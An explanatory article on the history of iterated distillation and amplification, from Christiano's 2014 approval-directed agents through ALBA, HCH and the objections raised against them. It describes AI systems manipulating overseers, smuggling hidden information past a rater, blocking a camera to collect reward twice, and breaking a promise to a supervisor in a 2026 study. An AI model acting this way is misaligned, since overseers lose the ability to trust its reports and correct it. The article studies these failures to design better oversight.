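# From approval-directed bootstrapping to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA)

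## What did approval-directed bootstrapping propose?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. A person works with help from the current AI system, a new system learns from what they produce together, and the cycle repeats. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later worked at OpenAI, developed the idea between 2014 and 2018. IDA is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to keep human supervision useful when an AI becomes more capable than its supervisors.

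The method grew out of two short essays from December 2014. On 1 December, Christiano described an AI that takes whatever action its human overseer would rate highest. On 21 December, he added that the same AI could help the overseer rate its actions, an idea he called approval-directed bootstrapping.

### Rating actions instead of setting goals

Most people who worried about advanced AI in 2014 pictured a goal-directed machine. Its designers give it an objective, and it picks the actions it expects to achieve it. If the objective is slightly wrong, a capable machine works against its users and has a reason to hide the problem from them, because they would correct it.

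Christiano's alternative, which Arbital's *Approval directed agents* gives in full, involves a human overseer, Hugh (H), and a learning machine, Arthur (X). For each decision, X estimates the rating R(a), from 0 to 1, that H would give each available action a after considering it at length. X then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)], where the expectation covers X's uncertainty about what H would say.

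A goal-directed chess program plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed one plays the moves that H would think good. The approval-directed design is worse for chess, but Christiano defends it partly on the basis of what happens when something goes wrong. If H is apathetic and rates everything carelessly, the resulting X behaves lackadaisically rather than vigorously pursuing a distorted version of H's values, and somebody notices.

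He also argued that approval is easier for the overseer, because H needs to know only what X knows to rate an action, whereas writing down a good goal for a very powerful machine requires evaluating whole futures. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay, Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. H only has to work out which box is the better bet given X's evidence, since X can do no better than choose that box. H does not have to find out where the diamond is.

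This design limits how well X can perform. Christiano puts the limit at "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability", because X acts only when the action looks good to both X and H. He gives several reasons why H might still want such a machine. X mostly predicts ratings without asking for them, so one H can oversee many copies of X. The imagined H can think for far longer than would be practical for a real person, with computers and assistants to help. H can also rate very small steps, such as which line a chess program should explore next. If X makes billions of small choices a second and each one reflects long thought by the imagined H, the whole system could be much smarter than H. The last reason, which was one item in a list in the first essay, is that X could advise H on how to be a better overseer.

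How H assigns ratings also matters, as Christiano's bridge example shows. X is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. X thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that H knows for certain whether it will. If H always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, X expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put. So X crosses, however bad a collapse would be, because the ratings don't reflect its severity.

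Christiano suggests using two remedies together. H can judge the action by what X knew beforehand, and reward crossing only if X knew that the bridge was safe. H can also make the ratings reflect the stakes, with a very low score for a disastrous crossing and a small penalty for needless caution. Suppose, for illustration, that a disastrous crossing scores 0, needless caution 0.995 and the right choice 1. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put now has one of about 0.995, so X stays put. Both remedies are easier to apply if H understands what X is thinking and why.

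According to *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, when the overseer rates by expected utility, an approval-directed agent's behavior depends on two decision theories (rules for choosing under uncertainty), the agent's own and the overseer's.

### Letting the overseer consult the learner

If X can do no better than H can judge, a smarter H would allow a better X. The bootstrapping proposal assumes that a weaker agent, given enough time to think, can supervise one that is a little smarter. The smarter agent can then oversee one that is slightly smarter again. Christiano expected this to continue until the limit was the available technology rather than the overseer.

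The rating of action a is what H would say if, instead of letting X take the action, someone asked H, "How do you rate action a?" The definition allows H to consult another instance of X while considering the action, for example about what might go wrong. That instance also chooses its replies by predicting H's ratings of them, and H may consult X again when rating those replies.

The definition therefore loops back on itself without end, and it is complete before X takes any action. (Christiano later studied an idealised form of the loop called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".) Nobody has to run the whole loop, though. Each time X proposes an action, the system asks H for a rating with some probability. It trains a model of H's judgments on these ratings, and X relies on the model the rest of the time.

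At the start, X has seen few ratings and can give H little help, so its training data come from a mostly unaided human. As X sees more ratings, it gives H better help, H becomes a better judge, and X learns from H's better ratings. Christiano later split this continuous process into separate steps of amplification and distillation.

A follow-up essay, Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, shows how the sampling might work in practice. Christiano uses two learning algorithms, A and B, with A as X. In 99% of cases the system carries out X's proposed action. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge it. If B does, H scores X on the proposal and B on the challenge, giving each +1 or −1, and the system then asks X for a new action. Before scoring, H may start any number of further agents of the same kind to look for faults in the proposal. These agents run more cautiously, with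 every action going to B for a possible challenge. Christiano stressed that someone could write this code with existing techniques, though he did not expect it to perform well.

Outside summaries kept the main idea but gave little detail about how it worked. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes approval-directed agents chained in a hierarchy, which makes the approvals of the human at the top more accurate.

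### Present approval and eventual approval

An AI that wants good ratings from a person could try to earn them, or it could manipulate the person into giving them. Much of the appeal of approval-direction depends on preventing this manipulation.

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, compares approval-directed agents to the solution to an older problem. A machine that predicts its future reward and acts to raise it has an incentive to tamper with the source of the reward, which Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The known solution is to have the machine score its plans with its current utility function, under which rewriting that function usually scores badly. In the hard problem, the score depends on a human's opinion, and the machine can raise it by manipulating the human. Approval-directed agents apply the corresponding solution by putting the human's judgment inside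 the process that chooses actions.

Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, bases the contrast on when H gives approval. An agent that maximises the approval H will eventually give has a reason to brainwash H, because a brainwashed H will approve. If the agent instead asks the present H about the plan to brainwash H, H gives the plan a low rating and the agent drops it.

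Christiano's 2014 version does not quite match that picture. When X learns from examples, it predicts what H will say later, if H says anything. A reader objected that X might then find and present an argument that would take over the mind of whoever entered the next rating. Christiano replied with an example in which X can either do nothing or hack H. A pure reward-maximiser compares the ordinary H's rating of doing nothing with the hacked H's rating of hacking. X instead evaluates both actions using the same estimate, p, of the chance that H ends up hacked.

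Suppose the ordinary H would rate doing nothing 0.9 and hacking 0, while the hacked H would rate doing nothing 0 and hacking 1. The reward-maximiser hacks, since 1 beats 0.9. If X thinks it will hack with probability p, it expects a rating of 0.9(1 − p) for doing nothing and p for hacking, so it hacks only if p is above roughly 0.47. X therefore has no standing incentive to hack, but believing that it probably will can lead it to do so. Christiano acknowledged this and pointed to two protections. Designers can keep single actions too small to contain a takeover, and they can ask for the rating H would give if the action did not happen. The bootstrapping definition includes the second protection through the words "instead of". But H still has to look at the proposal to rate it. In the abstract version on Arbital, Christiano concedes that training could favour actions that distort the judgment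 of anyone who merely views them, and adds that some researchers see this as a deal-breaker.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence on part of this idea. It names Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target and turns the concept into a training rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high total reward over the whole task. Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the agent learns only from the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In one test, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then make decisions based on the rewritten text. The model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the rewritten text under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

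The team then replaced the overseer's estimate with a score for the loan decision a frozen model reached when run forward from each action, and the smuggling came back. This is good evidence for basing approval on foresight and keeping it independent of outcomes. It is weaker evidence about manipulation in general, because a MONA agent can still gain by fooling its rater within a single step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect the agent to perform less well, since it will not learn excellent strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. The experiments did not test bootstrapping, because they never used the agent to strengthen the overseer.

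Byrnes wants to separate approval-direction from IDA because he does not expect IDA's algorithms to work very well. He sees two difficulties, building on worries that Demski raised. A human cannot inspect an AI's plans directly, because they might need billions or trillions of evaluations and the AI frames them in terms of its own inscrutable model of the world. A learned stand-in for H therefore has to evaluate them, and it may be wrong about what H would say.

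One small experiment suggests how such a stand-in might fail. *MONA* included a grid game in which the agent should push one block into a hole but can block a camera and collect the reward twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), ordinary training led to this cheat in 91.5% of runs, and MONA with a perfect overseer eliminated it. With the best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did what its designers intended in only 11.9% of runs, against 99.9% with the perfect overseer. These were pilot runs on a toy problem, but the agent failed by accomplishing too little, which is roughly the mild kind of failure Christiano had predicted.

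Byrnes also worries that the stand-in may not understand the plans it rates. An AI inventing new nanotechnology will consider ideas that the present H can't understand, so a faithful copy of H's judgment can't evaluate them. Demski had framed this worry in terms of competition with systems that plan ahead, while Byrnes's version restates Christiano's ceiling.

Byrnes cites human pride as evidence that approval-direction can work at all. Someone who admires an honest friend will often not trick that friend into thinking they are honest too, because they imagine the friend disapproving of the plan right now. This makes it plausible that a mind can be both generally intelligent and guided by present approval. It is weak evidence on the second difficulty, since the imagined friend needs opinions about honesty but not about nanotechnology. Byrnes says he does not know how to solve either problem.

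### What the proposal left open

Bootstrapping was Christiano's way past the ceiling, so much depends on how much H gains by consulting X. The 2014 proposal gives no measure of this. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano writes that users need only be close to their AI systems in ability, and that a person can take days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds. But extra time helps only if the person can eventually follow the reasoning. In his earlier concrete proposal on Arbital, he had listed "efficacy" as a hope, meaning that a human could evaluate proposals as if she were as smart as the agents helping her.

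The proposal is nearly as brief about training. X learns a model of H's judgments from sampled ratings, but the proposal doesn't specify how many ratings each stage needs, how to tell when X is good enough to help, or what to do with old ratings from a weaker overseer. It also leaves open what kind of machine the training would produce. X might pursue goals internally in order to predict H well, and Christiano thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether one could avoid this.

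H relies on X to judge X, and X has learned from earlier judgments of the same kind, so a mistake that both miss can pass into the next round of training data. In the first essay, Christiano argued that gradual changes are more predictable than sudden ones, and that each change can draw on stronger assistants than the last. This favors small steps, but smaller steps require more stages. If every stage had an independent 1% chance of introducing a lasting fault, a hundred stages would all go well only about 37% of the time. The proposal contains no argument that H and X would catch faults faster than they introduced them, and Christiano did not yet have experiments to cite. In the concrete version on Arbital, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had studied this kind of bootstrapping.

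## What changed in the framing between 2014 and 2018?

Christiano rewrote the bootstrapping proposal several times over the next four years. H still supervised X with X's own help, but the proposal changed from a design for an agent to a procedure for training one, and H's ratings became only one of the ways to train it.

The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, presents the versions out of chronological order. Christiano (2018) arranged them by topic in *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence of posts that began there on 29 October. The 2014 essays appear under "Basic intuition", after a statement of the problem. The part on the scheme opens with a summary from 2018 and closes with a post from October 2017, and two further parts cover open problems and possible approaches. Christiano thought the intuitions, though much less formal, might matter more than the scheme.

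### Splitting the loop in two

In February 2016 Christiano proposed a scheme called ALBA, which separates the helping and the learning that ran together in the 2014 loop.

H first trains a fast learner, X₁, to choose the actions that would get the best immediate feedback from H. Because H defines the feedback, X₁ makes no better decisions than H, but it makes them much faster. The amplification step uses many calls to X₁, possibly with H's guidance, to build a slower system that makes better decisions than X₁ or H alone. In the distillation step, this slower system provides the rewards that train a new fast learner, X₂. The next round starts from X₂.

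Separating amplification from distillation makes it easier to see that all the added ability has to come from amplification. Distillation on its own would produce weaker and weaker learners, since each one at best matches its overseer.

The goal also changed from 2014, when Christiano had mostly compared approval-direction with goal-direction as ways to design an agent. In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January, Christiano (2017) started from a "benchmark" AI that developers might build anyway and looked for an aligned counterpart, one that tries to do what its overseer wants. The counterpart had to be nearly as efficient as the benchmark and remain so as the underlying techniques improved. If it were much less efficient, developers would have an incentive to skimp on alignment. ALBA was his candidate counterpart to model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns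 from rewards by trial and error without using a model of the world to plan ahead.

The slides also turned the gap in the 2014 proposal into a requirement that H, X and extra time together outperform X while remaining aligned. The post *ALBA: can you be “aligned” at increased “capacity”?* called the proposal good in practice but questioned this requirement, arguing that "aligned" has no meaning separate from capacity. Its example is a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people can imagine. A more capable agent can bring about circumstances outside that range, where it's unclear what would count as a match.

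### A template, and a single agent again

In March 2017 Christiano restated ALBA as a general strategy with three replaceable parts. The first learns a reward function from the overseer. The second makes training robust, so that X stays "benign" (roughly what he later called aligned) in situations unlike its training. The third is amplification, such as giving H an hour to think and letting H consult X thousands of times in that hour. He now treated ALBA as one way to carry out this strategy, and considered the strategy much more important.

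Christiano also worked out how much the scheme might add to the cost of training, using targets rather than measurements. He supposed that learning the reward and making X robust would add 10%. The amplified overseer would cost 1,000 times as much to run as X, but training would call it only once for every 10,000 calls to X, adding another 10%. He said he would be happy with the total of 20%.

Training a series of ten learners could take ten times as long as training one, if each took as long as the last. Christiano saw a few ways around this. Earlier learners might train much faster than later ones. If each took only 20% as long as its successor, all the earlier ones together would add about 25% to the last learner's training time. Designers could also replace the series with a single learner, X, that learns from the amplified overseer while helping to form that overseer.

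The single-agent version is close to the continuous loop of 2014, and Christiano thought it more practical than a series. It also brings back the danger of circular judgment. If H relies on X's advice when setting rewards, X could manipulate the rewards in ways that favor more manipulation. Christiano suggested that H sometimes work without X, or consult an older copy of X, as game-playing programs trained by self-play sometimes do. Both remedies restore some of the separation between rounds. The single-agent version also makes it harder for designers to hold back X's learning so that its abilities grow gradually.

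He gave the basic strategy a chance "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually working for state-of-the-art model-free systems, and named robustness as the largest technical uncertainty.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano treated it as a proof of concept for his own loop of amplification and distillation.

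AlphaGo Zero learns a function p that predicts which move the program will finally choose and a function v that predicts who will win. To pick a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, using p and v to decide which continuations to explore. It then trains p to predict the outcome of the search directly. As p improves, the search gets stronger, so the target for p also changes.

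Christiano's version replaces p with X and the search with amplification, a process that calls X many times. If X answers questions, amplification might break a question into pieces and call X on each. X learns to predict what the whole process would decide. Training moves X toward a fixed point, where amplification no longer changes its decisions.

This description doesn't need a reward function, which was much of its appeal. Christiano thought it unclear where anyone would get a reward that faithfully tracked what people care about. If researchers could find a way to improve a system's decisions without changing what it was trying to do, they could apply it repeatedly. He thought that letting a system that was already close to aligned think for longer might qualify, but that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not.

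The analogy is weakest on how the learner's errors get corrected. One commenter pointed out that every game of Go eventually has a winner, which corrects p and v when they drift. IDA has no outside score of this kind. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this partly motivated his experiments. Another reader suggested that X is grounded too, because at the bottom of the process H answers without consulting X. The reply was that this holds for collecting training data but not for the simulated work in between. A simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, whereas a chain of bad answers to subquestions has no such check.

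*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) drew the same contrast with Expert Iteration, a closely related 2017 method that trains a learner to imitate a search guided by the learner itself. The search in Expert Iteration optimises an external objective, such as winning a board game, while in IDA the standard for a good answer is implicit in how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. The paper presented training without an external objective as its contribution. This would let IDA handle tasks that lack such an objective, but it also removes the check that makes self-play dependable.

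### Cotra's summary

The researcher Ajeya Cotra named the scheme iterated distillation and amplification in a 2018 summary. She began with a trade-off between narrow and broad training methods. Narrow methods, such as imitating a person or rating each step, carry less risk but keep an AI close to human ability. Broad methods, such as rewarding long-run results, can find strategies no human would think of, but they optimise a proxy for what people want. Cotra asked how to build an AI much more capable than the best humans if only the narrow methods were safe.

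Her answer fits in a few lines of pseudocode, given here with X for the learner, which she calls A:

```
def IDA(H):
    X ← random initialization
    repeat:
        X ← Distill(Amplify(H, X))
```

`Amplify` is an interactive process in which a person, H, calls the AI, X, many times to do better than they could alone. `Distill` uses narrow, robust training to produce an AI that performs a task its overseer already knows how to do. H is the same person in every round, and only X changes. The first X is random and useless, so H ignores it and the first round amounts to learning from H alone.

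Cotra's example is a personal assistant. H trains X₀ by imitation until it handles email and scheduling about as well as H would. X₀ is faster than H, and H can run many copies at once. H might ask one copy to find a time for a client's recurring meetings, another to decide what to order for the client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget, and then combine their work. The combined system is slow and resource-intensive but makes better decisions than X₀. H then trains X₁ to reproduce the combined system's results quickly, and starts the next round with copies of X₁.

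The example assumes that the first round already produces a nearly human-level assistant, which readers criticised as misleading. Christiano and colleagues instead start with a less capable X, which first learns to copy the simple answers H can give unaided. H then uses those answers to work out slightly harder ones.

Cotra called IDA a template with slots for procedures that did not yet exist. When a reader later asked *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, Christiano similarly replied that the algorithm was "still not really fleshed out", which was why he had described it as a research direction. In another comment, he wrote that even the human was not essential, because the process might start instead from a simple core of reasoning that accepts correction.

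### What became of approval

Christiano and colleagues introduced the method to machine-learning researchers as a way to get a training signal. A program can supply that signal for some tasks, for example by checking who won a game, and a person can supply it for others by labeling examples or judging performance. But a person can't do either well for tasks such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, and waiting years for results makes learning very slow. Developers therefore tend to train on a convenient substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, which a system can raise by manipulating the users.

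In the 2018 experiments, X learned to predict the amplified system's answers, not to earn ratings. Approval no longer appeared explicitly, but the authors listed this as a simplification and suspected that in "many important applications" they would learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximise it. Christiano was more direct in a comment on William_S's *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019). He said he usually named reinforcement learning as the intended distillation step, except perhaps in the AlphaGo Zero post. That post and the 2018 experiments made IDA look more like pure imitation than he intended.

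| | 2014: bootstrapping | 2016: ALBA | 2018: the paper's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | H, with help from X | H at first, then the amplified system | Nobody rates X; H's decomposition defines a good answer |
| What X learns from | Sampled ratings of actions | Rewards | Answers to predict |
| Where added ability comes from | H consulting X during training | A separate amplification step | Copies of X answering subquestions |

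### Imitation or approval?

One reader of Cotra's summary considered IDA safe if distillation trains each new model X to imitate the amplified system, but unsafe if it trains X to maximise a reward from that system. The reader asked for separate names for the two designs. In the imitation design, if X₀ is a rock and a human works with two copies of X in each round, then X₁ imitates one human, X₂ imitates a group of three, and Xₙ imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1. After ten rounds, X imitates a group made up only of humans, 1,023 in total.

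*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes imitative amplification from approval-based amplification. With unlimited data and computing power, imitative amplification leads to HCH, the tree of people consulting one another, while approval-based amplification leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model tries to win the approval of the part of the tree below it. Hubinger thought the second tree's safety would be much harder to guarantee, since the models might game the ratings.

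For example, suppose the amplified system would give a correct answer, which it rates 0.8, but would rate a certain persuasive wrong answer 0.95. Imitation trains X to give the correct answer. Reinforcement learning changes X in proportion to R(a)∇log p(a), where p(a) is the probability that X gives answer a and R(a) is the rating. Once X happens to give the wrong answer, training favors it over the correct one. In a comment on William_S's post, Wei Dai expected that long training would eventually find answers like this if the amplified system had any such weakness.

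William_S thought imitation had the same problem. H could search through many possible answers for the one the amplified system rates highest, and X would then learn to imitate the result of that search. Rohin Shah and Wei Dai objected that this was actually reinforcement learning, and that real imitation would train X on the answers the amplified system gives. William_S replied that H could still search under imitation, and that forbidding it might make the system much less capable. So imitation is safer only if H can solve hard problems without large searches for approval, and nobody in the exchange showed that H could.

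Approval has advantages of its own. Hubinger notes that people often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to come up with one, so a learner trained on approval might contribute ideas that no human would have had. It might also contribute bad ideas that sound convincing. According to a commenter's account of an email exchange, Christiano saw a different problem with imitation: the amplified system may become too capable for X to copy, and a poor copy of a very good answer isn't necessarily a good answer. X can still learn from ratings which of the answers it can produce is best.

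## What was made exact, and what remained an informal argument?

HCH, the tree of people consulting one another, is the most precisely defined part of Christiano's programme. He published it in January 2016 as his best attempt to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". His argument that a real learner could approach HCH while staying aligned was much less exact.

### A definition that refers to itself

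Suppose H has a machine that answers questions, and the machine answers each one exactly as H would if H could consult the machine. Write H(q; M) for the answer H gives to question q with the help of a machine M. HCH is then a machine for which

HCH(q) = H(q; HCH), for every question q.

The definition of HCH refers to HCH itself, so the result depends on what H asks. If H passes every question on unchanged, so does every copy of H, and nobody answers it. If H only asks questions smaller than the one H received, the process ends. For example, if H must add eight numbers but can only add two at a time, H can ask one copy for the sum of the first four and another for the sum of the last four. Each of those copies asks two more copies to add a pair, then adds the two results. H adds the last two sums to get the total, so seven people, including H, do one addition each.

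When every subquestion is smaller than its parent, the answers at the bottom determine all the others, and the equation has exactly one solution. Otherwise it can have many. For example, if H asks HCH the same question and repeats the reply, any answer satisfies the equation. One reader suggested a worse case, in which HCH returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that such questions leave HCH without a unique definition. He thought that anyone who found a bad solution would have to rule it out, and should not count on a method finding the right one by itself.

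The definition also takes H as given, so it doesn't settle how much HCH could do. Another reader asked about a tree ten levels deep, where each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions, for a total of about 1.1 billion days of human work. Christiano guessed that such a tree could start without calculus and develop general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers to one another's work, but he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

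Since nobody can build HCH, Christiano also defined versions that use real systems. In one, a predictor predicts what H would say after consulting that same predictor. In another, a learner maximises the evaluation given by an H who has consulted that same learner. Neither version can be more capable than the predictor or learner it uses. Christiano's intuition was that the second version could probably be as capable as its learner, but that the first probably couldn't be as capable as its predictor. He also saw a tension between capability and safety, because a more guarded H makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect H's interests.

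### The argument by induction

The argument that alignment survives each round appeared with ALBA in 2016 and rests on two lemmas. The first is that an aligned agent stays aligned and becomes more capable when given more time to think. The second is that a learner weaker than its aligned overseer becomes aligned by maximising the overseer's ratings. H is the first overseer, so X₁ is aligned by the second lemma. The slower system built from X₁ is aligned and more capable by the first lemma. That system can then train X₂, and the process can repeat for any number of rounds.

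Christiano did not prove either lemma, and he thought the weakest step was in the second. A learner that always chooses the top-rated action may choose one whose flaw the overseer missed. If the overseer badly overrates one action in 10,000, a learner that proposes actions at random will seldom propose an overrated one. But a learner that compares 100,000 actions will encounter about ten, and one of them may well have the highest rating.

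In the 2017 version of the strategy, Christiano claimed that every agent in the series is benign and that the last one performs as well as the best available systems. He wrote that he had formalised neither claim and did not know whether anyone could do so completely. His argument for the first claim was the same induction.

The second claim came closer to a proof. Christiano assumed that for any level of capability short of the maximum, amplification would lift some less capable agent above that level. He also assumed that amplifying a better agent never gives a worse result, and that each learner can do anything that both its overseer and the training algorithm can do. Suppose the series stalls below some ceiling that the training algorithm could exceed. On the way up, the series must pass an agent that amplification would lift above the ceiling. The next learner then ends up above the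 ceiling, so the series has not stalled.

This argument works if capability is a single scale. But Christiano treated most pairs of agents as incomparable, each better at some things, so the series may never surpass the agent in question. For example, if each learner in a series has one more skill than the last, from an infinite list, the series approaches having every skill. But no learner in it has all the even-numbered skills, so none surpasses an agent that does. Christiano acknowledged that the argument relied on a "leaky abstraction" of capability.

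Christiano's 20% target for training overhead came from exact arithmetic on assumed numbers (10% + 0.01% × 1,000). He did not know whether the amplified overseer would need a hundred, a thousand or a million times the resources of X. At a million, the same formula gives an overhead of about 10,000%, so training would take roughly a hundred times the resources. He later wrote that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a scheme. His estimate that the strategy had up to a 50% chance of working was therefore a judgment about parts that nobody had yet built.

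*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, a sympathetic critique of ALBA, argued that this kind of reasoning is hard to build on, because a researcher can believe amplification is plausible without having a model strong enough to prove anything from. A proof would need a model of people as thinkers with limited computing power. HCH would not work under any existing model, and if someone found one under which it did, they would still have to show that real people fit it.

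Christiano replied that he did not expect a formal argument for amplification. He wanted plausible assumptions about the world and very good evidence for them. Wei Dai then asked how any amount of data could rule out rare cases in which the process goes wrong. Christiano answered that he had less to show than Dai supposed. The process had to become smarter, which experiments could test, and it had to avoid introducing harmful optimisation. He admitted that the second property was hard to formalise.

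### Whether distillation preserves alignment

Cotra's summary listed three conditions that she thought were necessary for IDA but probably not sufficient. Distillation and amplification must each preserve alignment, and at least some people must be able to gain ability without limit through repeated amplification.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher on AI risk, challenged the first condition in 2018. He argued that training can check that a system does a given task, but not that it does only that task. His example was an AI that writes a program for solving Rubik's Cubes. A test can confirm that the program solves them, but it's much harder to confirm that the program doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals.

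Yudkowsky granted that perfect imitation would avoid this problem, since an exact copy of a decent person has that person's properties and no others. But he thought imitating a person exactly was harder than outperforming them at the task. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI that could imitate people exactly would already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

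Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He had two other safeguards in mind. The first, which he called informed oversight, is for an overseer smarter than the learner to see enough of the learner's thinking to notice when it has chosen an action for the action's harmful side effects. The second is for designers to search for the situations in which the learner is most likely to behave badly, or for proof that it won't. He considered both safeguards hard, open problems, and said a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him the plan was doomed.

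The induction is weaker than it first looks. Readers of Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019) were still unsure what the safety case depended on. One had wavered between the safety of imitating a human, a tendency for nearly aligned systems to correct themselves, and new techniques for preventing worst-case failures. That reader took Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky as support for the last of these. The list notes that existing write-ups seemed to have neglected the risk of rewarding the wrong thing during distillation.

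More recent evidence on what a learner picks up from rewards comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models follow the grader that scores them or the people the grader is supposed to serve. The grader usually rewards what those people want, so the team trained two copies of a model on invented documents that separated the two. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

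*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports results for versions of OpenAI's o3 taken from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

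This was not a test of IDA, because the grader was not an amplified overseer and the method did not use informed oversight. But the second lemma assumes that a learner trained on ratings will come to want what its overseer wants, and here more training made a learner more responsive to the ratings themselves. That difference could matter a great deal in IDA, because X also advises H, often on subquestions where nobody rates the advice.

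### Whether amplification preserves alignment

Yudkowsky's other main objection was to the second condition. He argued that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Good people who follow simple rules for moving symbols around could together run a computer program that none of them understands. If the program does harm, they won't stop it, despite their good intentions, because nobody can see what it is doing.

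Yudkowsky asked how people who know only arithmetic, and each have one day to work, could together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. The people are bright enough to learn algebra by the end of the day. He did not see how they could do it without blindly operating a larger algorithm that actually solved the problem, and in that case, he argued, their alignment would not carry over to the whole system.

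Christiano accepted that aligned parts can add up to a misaligned system, but he claimed that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this kind of optimisation and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it. He traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether people can split hard thinking into pieces, and proposed finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results. The organisation Ought was already collecting evidence on Cotra's second and third conditions.

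In his reply, Christiano identified what has to be true but did not show that it is. He gave no test for harmful optimisation that would work on a large tree of people who each see only one small part.

### Whether people can keep gaining ability

Yudkowsky also questioned the third condition. In his example, a neural network's Go moves improve when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training new networks to jump straight to the result of a longer run won't get past that point, because the network gets no outside signal of whether it is winning. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting H think for as long as necessary. He expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

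Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a learner could not copy this kind of progress even if people made it. In his example, a program learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps by changing its own weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. A second network learns to predict the first one's moves, and then its weights are frozen. To keep improving as the first program did, the second would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes using only its temporary internal activity, which Byrnes considers impossible in practice. He likewise thinks a language model can imitate a man before and after a month of studying new mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not well enough to imitate someone spending years building a new field.

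Some readers replied that a language model can write notes to itself and learn from them. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment, which nobody had tried in practice, about a model that has never seen linear algebra but can consult textbooks on it. The model reads the books and its own notes with the same weights each time it produces a word, so he predicted that it would never understand them. One reader thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to itself.

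In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes uses this argument to support his view that IDA systems would never be powerful enough to matter much, either as a danger or as a solution. A reader countered that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from the FrontierMath collection, and suspected that the case against powerful IDA systems would also wrongly rule out results like this one.

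Byrnes's argument applies more clearly to a single frozen learner than to IDA as a whole, because he sets aside systems in which a program keeps gathering data and retraining the model, and IDA retrains X in every round. It is still in doubt whether H and a fixed X can, within a single round, work out anything new enough for the next X to learn. His argument is also about learning by imitation, whereas Christiano usually had rewards in mind.

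### Failures that multiply

Even if all three conditions usually hold, rare failures can build up. Christiano noted in 2017 that an agent might be benign only with high probability, and that the chance of error could grow exponentially from round to round.

Suppose X fails 0.1% of the time, each round of amplification makes ten calls to the current learner, and any failed call spoils the answer. If the failures are independent and distillation copies the amplified system's failure rate exactly, the rate after n rounds is

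1 − 0.999^(10ⁿ).

That gives a failure rate of about 1% after one round, 9.5% after two and 63% after three. These figures hold only if the calls fail independently. If they all failed on exactly the same occasions, the rate would stay at 0.1%.

The 2018 sequence proposes two remedies. The first, reliability amplification, turns a system that misbehaves with some small probability ε into one of similar ability that misbehaves much less often. The simplest method is to take a majority vote of three copies, which fails only if at least two copies fail. The chance of that is 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.0003% when ε is 0.1%. A round of ten such votes has a failure rate of about 0.003%, still well below the original 0.1%. With ten votes per round, voting reduces the failure rate as long as ε is below about 3%, but it also triples the number of calls.

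Voting also needs the copies to fail independently, so three identical copies of X would not help. Good answers must also match. On an open-ended question, two aligned copies may give different answers while a third gives a harmful one, leaving no majority. Choosing among the three at random leaves the failure rate at ε. Christiano hoped that aligned copies could recognise one another's answers better than chance, since even a modest advantage would reduce the rate and repetition could reduce it further. Long sequences of decisions are harder still, because three copies that all behave correctly may each start with a different action.

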